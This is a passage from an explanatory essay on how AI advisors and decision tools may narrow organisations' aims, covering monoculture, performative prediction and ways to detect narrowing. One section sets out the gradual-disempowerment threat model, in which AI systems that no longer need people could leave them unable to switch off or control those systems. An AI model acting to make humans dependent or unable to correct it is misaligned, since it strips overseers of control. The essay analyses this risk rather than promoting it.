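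| People stopped collecting what it ignored | Credit-rating models | All the others |

Only the credit-rating models met all four, and they are also the clearest case of people giving less weight to something and then being unable to recover it quickly. Demand from outsiders also led to gaming, because companies have no reason to design a product to pass a test unless buyers or regulators care about the result. In New Left Review, MacKenzie and Bamford describe gaming as something that happens to models with a regulatory function, whether a government or private investors gave them that function.

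The conditions are not all necessary. Participants in the BCG experiment could ignore the matrix without penalty, and it still changed their choices within half an hour. Landlords were under no outside pressure to use rent software, yet what they learned about emptier buildings may be the hardest change to reverse. These nine tools are also a poor sample, because researchers and journalists mostly wrote about them after something had gone wrong or changed. A fair test would also include tools that met the conditions but changed nothing.

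### Can a false theory make itself true?

Management scholars have argued over a broader version of this question. In 2005, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton claimed that social science theories, especially economists' assumption that people are self-interested, can create the behavior they predict. They argued that a theory influences how companies organize work, what people expect of each other, and the words people use, which in turn affect the alternatives they think of.

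Suppose a company's managers believe that staff work hard only for money. They introduce individual bonuses and stop relying on people to help each other unpaid. Staff who liked helping either leave or stop helping, and three years later a survey finds that nearly everyone works for the bonus. The managers' belief now looks correct, although it was false when they adopted it.

Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Organizational Economics*, replied that a theory can fulfill itself only under certain conditions. They also defended strong incentives and argued that self-interest, rightly understood, helps produce good results for individuals and society. Someone who shares their view could say that the bonuses in the example lasted because they suited most of the staff from the start.

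Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, objected that limits this strict would allow only true theories to have a lasting effect on society. They agreed that not every theory can confirm itself. According to the paper's abstract, a theory can do so only if people know it and can act on it, and its supporters have the power to rearrange institutions to fit it. Felin and Foss (2009), in *Performativity of Theory, Arbitrary Conventions, and Possible Worlds*, answered that this view rests on a scientifically problematic idea of how theory relates to social reality.

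Contact with reality protects people from false beliefs much better than from a change of aims. Option pricing supports Felin and Foss on beliefs about facts, since traders would have dropped a badly wrong formula once it lost them money. But no financial loss can show a company that it was wrong to stop caring about training. If training never paid for itself, the company's accounts will look better without it.

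One of the conditions that Ferraro and colleagues set, that people must know the theory, may not apply to AI advisors. A manager who acts on an AI advisor's recommendation may be applying a theory without having heard of it.

### What is new about AI advisors

A manager can ask an AI advisor to consider that a town depends on the company's plant, or that the staff have been loyal through bad years, without anyone having to put a number on either. The advisor can give a hospital different advice from a hotel, and can argue against its own recommendation on request. The BCG matrix could do none of this. AI advisors could therefore widen what an organization considers, as one did for some of the stronger Kenyan business owners.

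Written advice also doesn't put everything on one scale, so AI advisors need not meet the first condition. But a company can easily bring the scale back by asking the advisor to score each proposal out of 100. Once head office sorts 200 proposals by score, what the advisor wrote about the town has little effect on which ones it funds.

#### Advice that comes with reasons

A rating or a forecast is one input to a decision. Park argues that language models go further by proposing an action and a plausible justification for it, in a form that a busy manager can adopt unchanged. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs a plan drafted by an AI advisor still has formal authority but may have given up much of the real authority.

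Giving reasons can help managers catch mistakes that they couldn't find in a bare score. This works only if people check the reasons carefully, and the professionals who checked GPT-5's answers missed many wrong conclusions that its own reasoning contradicted. Reasons may also make advice harder to refuse, because if a manager ignores a well-argued recommendation and the decision turns out badly, there will be a record of the argument they rejected. This is a guess about how companies will behave, since nobody seems to have measured it.

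#### One supplier, many decisions

The BCG matrix dealt with investment, and RealPage's software dealt with rents. One AI advisor can help the same company with hiring, prices, suppliers and strategy, so a single bias in its advice could affect all of these decisions.

A company can also change its discount rate or edit its own spreadsheet, but it can't retrain a commercial language model. Park describes three levels of control. The supplier sets the model's values in training, the company writes standing instructions and decides where to use the model, and the employee words the request. If the supplier releases an update, the advice may change overnight in every company that uses the model, even though no one there decided on a new policy. Park recommends that companies repeat their tests after each update.

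Central control also has an advantage. The maker of the hospital program could begin to correct the program's bias for all its customers by changing what it predicted. Nobody could have corrected hurdle rates that way, because each company's finance department set its own.

Park also suggests that companies will tend to hand AI advisors the decisions that cause the most internal conflict, such as those that set safety against speed, because an outside answer saves managers an argument. Over the years, managers may get worse at settling such arguments themselves and depend more on the supplier's values. Park didn't test this, but if it happens, companies could lose practice in deciding what matters most, as well as information.

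#### Narrowing away from profit

Most of the leanings researchers have found in language models are away from profit. The models tend to favor the long term, helping workers rather than replacing them and, in the aligned version of Llama, customers. People who worry about decision tools usually expect them to push organizations toward profit, but these leanings can also narrow a company's aims if the advice plays down profit.

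In the earlier example, an invented company had to choose between project A, with 10 points of profit and no training, and project C, with 6 points of profit and 9 of training. If its owners value a point of training at 0.3 points of profit, A is worth 10 to them and C is worth 8.7. If an AI advisor persuades them to choose C without changing what they value, they lose 1.3 points by their own standards. If they later come to value training more because the advisor keeps recommending it, they will no longer see choosing C as a loss.

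Such a lean might help a company that leans too far the other way. For example, advice that favors the long term could partly offset an inflated hurdle rate. But the same advice would push a company with a sensible hurdle rate into projects that take too long to pay off.

### How a more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

Many companies may use the same AI advisor because it is better than their own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can make them all worse off, even if each company is right to adopt it. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted, but the companies can end up worse off without any such shock.

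A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 3 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and candidates accept any offer. Each firm ranks the candidates and hires the highest-ranked one still available. A ranking is either correct or mistakenly puts the best candidate last, with the other two in the right order.

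Using its own judgment, each firm makes this mistake 40 percent of the time, independently of the other firm. A program available to both makes it 20 percent of the time, but gives them the same ranking. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | If the other firm uses its own judgment | If the other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgment | 5.7 | 5.4 |
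| Firm uses the program | 6.8 | 5.5 |

A firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 5.5 each. They would have got 5.7 each if both had used their own judgment.

If both firms use the program, it overlooks the best candidate 20 percent of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. If they judge separately, the second firm can hire someone the first overlooked, so the best candidate goes without a job only if both firms overlook them. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. A program that overlooked the best candidate less than 16 percent of the time would leave both firms better off than judging separately.

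Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers far more general kinds of error. It assumes that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's, and that it does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these assumptions, however accurate the firms' own judgment is, there is a more accurate program that both will adopt and that will make their hires worse on average. The assumptions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, but in another, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

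#### How large is the loss?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the firms' total is about 4 percent lower than if they had used their own judgment. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan also note that such a loss would be hard to detect as it happened, because nothing visibly fails.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defense of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human judgments are not independent either. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Suppose that in the example, when one firm overlooks the best candidate, the other also does so 60 percent of the time. Both then miss that person in 24 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.6), and the shared program is the better choice.

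They also show that a shared program can work well if it pools many separate judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an average of everyone's estimates hired the best people. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. Pooling may be impractical, though, because someone has to pay for all the separate judgments.

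Firms can also stop using a shared program if they would gain by finding new information. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that, when firms are free to choose, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. Getting only half of the best possible result would still be a serious loss, so the proven limit is less reassuring than the smaller gap in typical cases.

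#### Options nobody tries again

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that users of a shared tool may stop experimenting. If a good option happens to do badly in its first few trials, a tool that always recommends the option with the best record will stop recommending it, and nobody will find out that the early results were bad luck. In their simulations, separate groups that each learned only from their own members' results were collectively more likely to identify the better of two options than one large group that shared all its results.

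Suppose early bad luck has a 30 percent chance of making every company that relies on a given record permanently give up on the better of two strategies. If all companies rely on one record, there is a 30 percent chance that they all give up on it. If five groups keep separate records, the chance that all five give up on it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. On average, 30 percent of companies end up with the worse strategy either way, but with separate records there is nearly always a successful group for the others to copy.

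This may matter more for AI advisors than the hiring result does. The hiring model assumes that all firms want the same thing and differ only in how well they recognize it, so it can't show their aims becoming more alike. A shortage of experiments, however, could affect those aims. If nearly every hotel follows the advice to be distinctive, later models will have few recent accounts of plain, cheap hotels that did well, or of owners content to run one. The effect would be weaker if a single model gave different people different advice, as it did in the donation experiment.

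### If institutions stop needing people

Even if an AI advisor gave every company excellent and varied advice, there would still be reason to worry about what companies aim for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, and may serve them less as AI takes over the work people do.

In their account, people influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools even if its leaders don't care about education.

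Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. If bad schools reduce wages by a tenth, it loses $8. If AI companies' profits later supply $95 of every $100 and wages only $5, the same fall in wages costs it 50 cents. The leaders may be no more selfish than before, but bad schools now barely hurt the budget.

Competition speeds this up, because companies that keep people in charge may lose business to companies that don't. Problems can also spread from one institution to another, for example when companies that have replaced their workers use their profits to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to influence what happens to them or even to secure food and energy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone.

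The rent software is a small example of the dependence they describe. Renters had some protection as long as owners relied on leasing agents who sympathized with renters. Renters could lose that protection even if the owners stayed just as kind.

#### Replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that this kind of outcome is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI systems could give humanity more effective control. This is a strong objection to treating every delegated decision as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* similarly holds that deferring to an AI system is not harmful in itself but becomes harmful if, for example, it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to make value judgments that are not their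 own.

Whether Davidson's point holds depends largely on whose wishes the AI system follows. It holds if the system serves the public. But if a company treated its staff well only because it needed them, a system that faithfully serves the company will help it treat them worse once it no longer needs them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have usually met conflict and organized resistance. For example, renters, state governments and the Justice Department went to court over the rent software, and RealPage had to accept limits on it.

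But renters could resist because they had votes and courts that would hear them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect a weaker party only while the stronger one still depends on it or would lose a lot in a conflict. If AI systems no longer needed people, the law would protect people only as long as someone could enforce it, and people would then have to worry about the enforcer's aims. This answers Jedlička for a distant future when that dependence has ended, but it is a much weaker answer for the next few years, when governments still need voters and workers. Most executives in the central banks' survey had not yet seen AI affect employment at their firm.

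Organizations can also make it easier to stop using an AI advisor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization may have the right to switch off an AI system but be unable to because it has no other way to do the work. To avoid this, organizations can keep experienced staff, maintain a backup system and rehearse the changeover. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to do the opposite and cut training for skills the companies think AI will soon replace, perhaps years before it can. If they are right, a company that wants to stop relying on its AI advisor could be in the same position as a bank in 2007 that wanted to know which borrowers had insecure jobs.

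## How narrowing could be detected

An organization that noticed narrowing early could still recover the proposals, information and skills it was losing. Most organizations that use a forecasting tool check whether its forecasts come true, but a tool can forecast accurately and still do harm.

Suppose a program predicts that each patient in a group will need 14 days in a nursing home, when without the program they would stay 18. While staff ignore the forecast, its measured error is four days. Then managers tell staff to enforce it, as naviHealth reportedly did with nH Predict. Every patient now leaves on day 14, so the measured error falls to zero, and the new records contain no 18-day stays that would reveal the program's mistake.

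### When people make a forecast come true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. In one example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) stands for the data that result when people act on that model, and the model's true error is

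PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

When forecasts stop matching events, companies usually retrain the model on newer data. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Otherwise, the model may keep changing each time it is retrained.

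A stable model can still be a bad guide to what people need. Once nursing home staff enforce a 14-day forecast, retraining produces 14 days again. A 10-day forecast would be just as stable if staff enforced it.

The model with the lowest error can still give the wrong probabilities. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To use illustrative numbers, the chance of heads might be 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because it makes the true chance 75 percent. A forecast of 83 percent raises the true chance only to 77 percent, yet it has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188). The exaggerated forecast has lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. More elaborate checks may not help much. *Revisiting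 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape events and still make predictions that a broad set of statistical tests cannot distinguish from the true outcomes.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could hurt patients. In its example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumors because they are expected to live longest. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients radiotherapy helped most.

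In an invented version with equal numbers of both kinds of patient, everyone gets radiotherapy at first, and 60 percent of those with slow-growing tumors and 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumors don't get radiotherapy, their survival drops to 20 percent. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a better score than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. This measure rises from 60 to 71 percent, so the model looks better because more patients died.

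Accuracy can also fall because a tool is useful. If doctors give preventive drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of those heart attacks never happen and the predicted risks look too high. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, and so is useless for choosing treatments. Their proofs cover a simple case, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one, but that is enough to show that accuracy is the wrong thing to monitor on its own.

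Even when a forecast is right, enforcing it prevents an organization from learning that it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can affect how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. For example, the record is the same whether a patient went home on day 14 because they were ready or because their insurer stopped paying.

An AI advisor that recommends a strategy gives a company even less to check. If a hotel follows advice to become distinctive, it never finds out how it would have done as a cheap, plain hotel. Organizations therefore need other ways to detect narrowing, which are listed below roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

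### Records of aims and first judgments

The easiest precaution is to write down the organization's aims, and how much each one counts, before anyone uses the tool. A list of aims is not enough, because people can keep the list but apply it differently, as in Nguyen's application capture. Recording trade-offs is more informative. For example, a hotel chain could record that it would give up $80,000 of profit to raise guest satisfaction by 10 points, but not $120,000. Its managers could also decide on ten invented proposals, with the results of each stated as certain, and then decide on the same proposals two years later without the tool. If they reject proposals they previously accepted, their priorities have probably changed.

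This method fails if people write down the priorities they would like to have, so it helps to compare the record with decisions from the previous few years. A change in priorities may also be deliberate. A board that cares less about guest satisfaction after a bad recession may have good reasons, and should record them when it changes its mind.

The organization can then ask people to record their own judgment before they see the advice. Suppose that in the first year managers assess 100 proposals and initially choose the option with better service for 60 of them. After reading the advice, they choose it for only 40. The advice has apparently shifted 20 decisions away from better service.

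The gap between first and final choices becomes harder to interpret as people learn what advice to expect. By the third year, managers might make better service their first choice in 42 of 100 similar cases and their final choice in 40. Their first choices would have moved 18 points toward the advice since the first year, but a company that looked only at the third year would miss this and conclude that the advice hardly matters. The managers may be guessing what the advisor will recommend, or they may now share its priorities. This method also cannot rule out a change in business conditions.

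People can also defeat the method by reading the advice first and filling in the form afterward. The software could withhold the advice until they have entered a choice, but writing down a choice may make people reluctant to abandon it, which would reduce the influence the method is meant to measure.

### Outcomes the tool leaves out

The nursing home could track how many patients return to the hospital and how many can dress themselves when they leave. If the forecast error falls to zero while readmissions rise from 15 to 21 percent, staff are probably sending people home too early. Tracking these outcomes takes more work than keeping records of decisions because someone has to collect information that the tool does not use, perhaps for years. They also have to choose the right outcome in advance, and readmissions can rise for other reasons, such as a bad flu season.

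Sometimes using a tool prevents the outcome that would show whether it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers this treatment only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent, and the model predicts less than that for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without the treatment, more of them die, so later data seem to confirm the model. If the machine improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not notice, because none of them would be receiving the treatment.

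*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. With enough data, researchers could also identify cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite a poor one. A company could do something similar if it recorded which decisions involved AI advice and which went against it. These cases are a biased sample, however. A doctor who treats a patient despite a poor prediction may have seen a hopeful sign that the model did not account for, so such patients might do better than others with the same prediction.

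### Testing whether the advice can change

A company can also test the AI advisor directly. Park's experiments, which measured whether pressure could reverse a model's recommendation, are a useful template. The company would write dilemmas from its own business and put each one to the advisor many times. It would then repeat them after a change of priority it considers legitimate, such as a board decision to put keeping staff ahead of profit for a year, or the reverse. If the recommendation stays the same, the company cannot rely on the advisor to follow its priorities on that subject.

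Park gives the example of an organization that the law requires to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria. A supplier may have trained its model so strongly against discrimination that the model cannot recommend such an allocation. The organization then has to accept the limit, change suppliers or decide without AI.

Running the same dilemmas on models from several suppliers shows how much the advice depends on whose model the company bought. In Park's dilemmas, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in four of nine tests about fairness and three of nine about autonomy. It reversed none of Claude Haiku 4.5's recommendations in either group. There were few tests, and a difference between two models does not show which gave better advice. Two models that agree may also both be wrong, because they may share the same bias.

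A model that reverses easily may be going along with whoever is asking, so the company should include some requests the model ought to refuse, such as a request to hide a safety defect because sales are falling. Even a thorough test covers only what the advisor recommends. The company still needs its records of first judgments to find out whether managers follow those recommendations.

### Introducing or withdrawing the tool

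The best evidence comes from comparing decisions made with the tool to similar decisions made without it. Perdomo and colleagues' theory compares models with one another but omits the case of having no model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that case, which makes it possible to define the effect of using a tool.

A company with 40 branches could pick 20 at random to get the advisor in January and give it to the rest a year later. Every branch gets it eventually, so managers may object less than they would to a permanent control group. During the first year, the advisor should be the only systematic difference between the two groups.

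The company could later take the advisor away from some randomly chosen branches for a few months. If these branches go back to their old priorities, the effect depended on having the tool. If they don't, the effect has outlasted the tool, perhaps because people have stopped making certain proposals, lost the information they would need, or come to want different things.

If the tool is useful, such trials deprive some branches of its benefits. Staff in those branches who use their own AI accounts anyway will hide part of the effect. Forty branches may also be too few to detect a small change, and a few months without the tool may not be long enough for old habits to return.

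An outage can serve as an unplanned withdrawal of an AI tool. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, cites a study by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao. They found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in how much returns varied, and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders do not choose when an outage happens, so this is better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users. But if heavy demand causes some outages, they may coincide with unusual days in the market. An outage of a few hours also cannot show whether years of using ChatGPT have changed what investors want.

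### Estimating weights from past choices

A company that has records from branches with and without an advisor can estimate how much weight each group gives to an aim. In an invented example, managers at a repair company often choose between a cheaper plan and one that would raise a branch's service score by 20 points. If they give up 15 points of profit for the higher score, they value a point of service at 0.75 points of profit or more. If they refuse to give up 17, they value it at 0.85 or less. The best guess is about 0.8.

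| Profit given up for 20 points of service | Weight needed to accept | All branches, before | Branches without the advisor, after | Branches with the advisor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 7 | 0.35 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 13 | 0.65 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| 15 | 0.75 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 17 | 0.85 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Estimated weight on service | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

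In the branches that use the advisor, the weight on service fell from 0.8 to 0.3. It also fell in the other branches, from 0.8 to 0.7, perhaps because the whole company was short of money. The estimated effect of the advisor is the difference between the two changes:

(0.3 − 0.8) − (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.4

Real managers are less consistent than this. They may accept a loss of 13 one month and refuse it the next. A statistician would therefore estimate the probability that they choose better service, for example with the formula

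probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w × S − P) / k))

Here S is the gain in service, P is the profit given up, w is the weight on service, and k measures how inconsistent the choices are. If w is 0.8 and k is 2, managers who could gain 20 points of service by giving up 13 points of profit would do so 82 percent of the time. The statistician looks for the values of w and k that best fit all the recorded choices.

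The estimate of −0.4 assumes, among other things, that both groups of branches would have changed by the same amount without the advisor. If head office gave the advisor to the branches in the worst financial trouble, those branches might have cut back on service anyway. Assigning the advisor to branches at random would deal with this problem.

The estimate of 0.4 is also correct only if the advisor did not affect the branches without it. If managers in those branches copied the branches that had it, the advisor caused some of the fall from 0.8 to 0.7, and its full effect was larger than 0.4.

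The figures for profit and service must also mean the same thing to managers throughout. If the advisor persuades them that customers barely notice a higher service score, their change in belief will look like a change in aim in the calculation. Hypothetical proposals with guaranteed results help to avoid this.

Finally, managers can only choose among the proposals they receive. If staff stop suggesting ways to improve service, there may be no choices left from which to estimate the weight. The company should therefore also count the proposals of each kind that staff submit.

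### Why one organization cannot see convergence

The managers of a hotel that follows advice to become distinctive see only their own sensible decision. Only someone who compares many hotels can tell whether nearly all of them have made the same decision.

A simple measure of convergence is how often two firms picked at random have made the same choice. If a share p of firms choose option A and the rest choose B, the probability is

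p² + (1 − p)²

If firms split evenly between two options, two firms picked at random agree half the time. If 90 percent choose the same option, they agree 82 percent of the time (0.81 + 0.01).

Agreement can rise because everyone has learned the right answer. If 90 percent of trucking companies now inspect their brakes every year and only half used to, that is probably good news. To find out whether convergence is harmful, researchers need to know more than how many firms agree.

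Researchers could first check whether firms in different situations still choose differently. Suppose A is the better option for half of the firms and B for the other half. If 90 percent choose A, at least 40 percent have made the wrong choice. Deciding which option suits each firm is difficult, and researchers should do it before they see what the firms chose.

They could also compare firms that use the same AI supplier with firms that use different ones, as Calder-Wang and Kim did with rent software. If firms agree because they are all learning the right answer, their choice of supplier should make little difference. If firms in similar markets agree 82 percent of the time when they share a supplier and 60 percent of the time when they don't, the supplier's advice is probably part of the reason. But similar firms may prefer the same supplier, which would make its influence look larger than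 it is. The comparison could also miss convergence if models from different companies give the same advice, as they often did in Collier's experiment.

Where later events reveal the right answer, researchers can check whether organizations make the same mistakes. If two banks each misjudge 20 percent of loans and their errors are independent, they will both misjudge 4 percent of loans. If they both misjudge 15 percent, something is leading them into the same errors.

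This doesn't work for aims, so researchers could instead use each firm's choices to estimate how much weight it gives each aim, then measure how widely those weights vary across firms. If the weight on service used to range from 0.2 to 1 across an industry and now ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, the firms' aims have become more alike, even if the average is still 0.6.

All of these comparisons require confidential information from many firms. Competitors that shared it with one another might use it to coordinate, as the Justice Department accused RealPage's customers of doing. A regulator or an independent research group could collect it more safely.

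### What financial authorities monitor

Financial regulators have done more than most to watch for shared AI risks, partly because similar decisions by many banks can cause a crisis. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

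Monitoring was still at an early stage that year. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, one from an international organization and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected some data on how financial firms use AI, but few looked for signs that AI was making firms' market decisions more alike. Fewer than half collected data every year and none did so more often, although a supplier can release several new models in a year.

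The Board reported that there was no direct measure of such convergence, and still little evidence that AI-driven correlations were affecting markets. It proposed some indirect measures, the most relevant of which is to count how many firms use each widely used model or source of training data. Authorities could also check whether prices move together more in markets where firms use more AI, and find out how much AI systems decide without human involvement.

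The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms about AI every two years. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a result from the latest survey in November. The 53% figure shows how much firms' most important AI systems depend on outside suppliers, but it does not by itself show how many firms depend on the same supplier or whether their decisions have become more alike.

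The Bank is also using simulations to study this question. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities to learn when AI trading agents might start to herd. The work could also explore how to design the agents' objectives to account for public policy. Breeden said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined what might happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

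The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record much the same view among industry and academic experts convened by the two British authorities. Members said that correlated errors can spread slowly between firms and may become apparent only when someone compares the firms. Individual members suggested testing several firms together and having firms voluntarily report their AI systems' outputs. According to the minutes, these suggestions should not be read as a sign of future policy.

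The number of firms that share a model may be a poor guide to how similarly they behave. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated financial decisions with two kinds of AI. Agents that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which people withdraw money because they expect others to. Language models were less prone to runs, and they behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Two banks using the same language model might therefore act differently, much as one model suggested different donations to different people.

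EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research which found that using the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks, even if they use it for different tasks. The researchers called for better data on AI use. But one supplier's failure could stop one bank from detecting fraud and another from managing its investments, even if the banks had not made similar choices or adopted similar aims.

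Regulators' other questions have less to do with narrowing. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank could answer all of these satisfactorily while its lending officers gave less and less weight to anything the AI left out. Regulators could extend the surveys to cover this, for instance by giving a sample of banks the same invented loan applications every year and comparing their decisions.

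### When the indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to measures of narrowing too. If a regulator limited how many banks could use one model, a bank could modify the model slightly and report it as its own. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms already classify such models as third-party and others as internal.

Measures within a company are just as easy to game. If head office wants managers to reject 15 percent of the advisor's recommendations, managers can meet the target by rejecting trivial ones. If it tracks the estimated weight managers give to service, a manager can exaggerate how much profit a service plan will cost, so that accepting the plan looks like a stronger commitment to customers than it is.

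Companies can reduce this problem by leaving the indicators out of bonuses, changing the test cases regularly, and having someone outside the branch collect the data. Using several indicators should also help, as it did against surrogation. Even then, managers who see that the weight on service is steady every quarter may assume that customers are happy, so the company should also ask customers whether they are.
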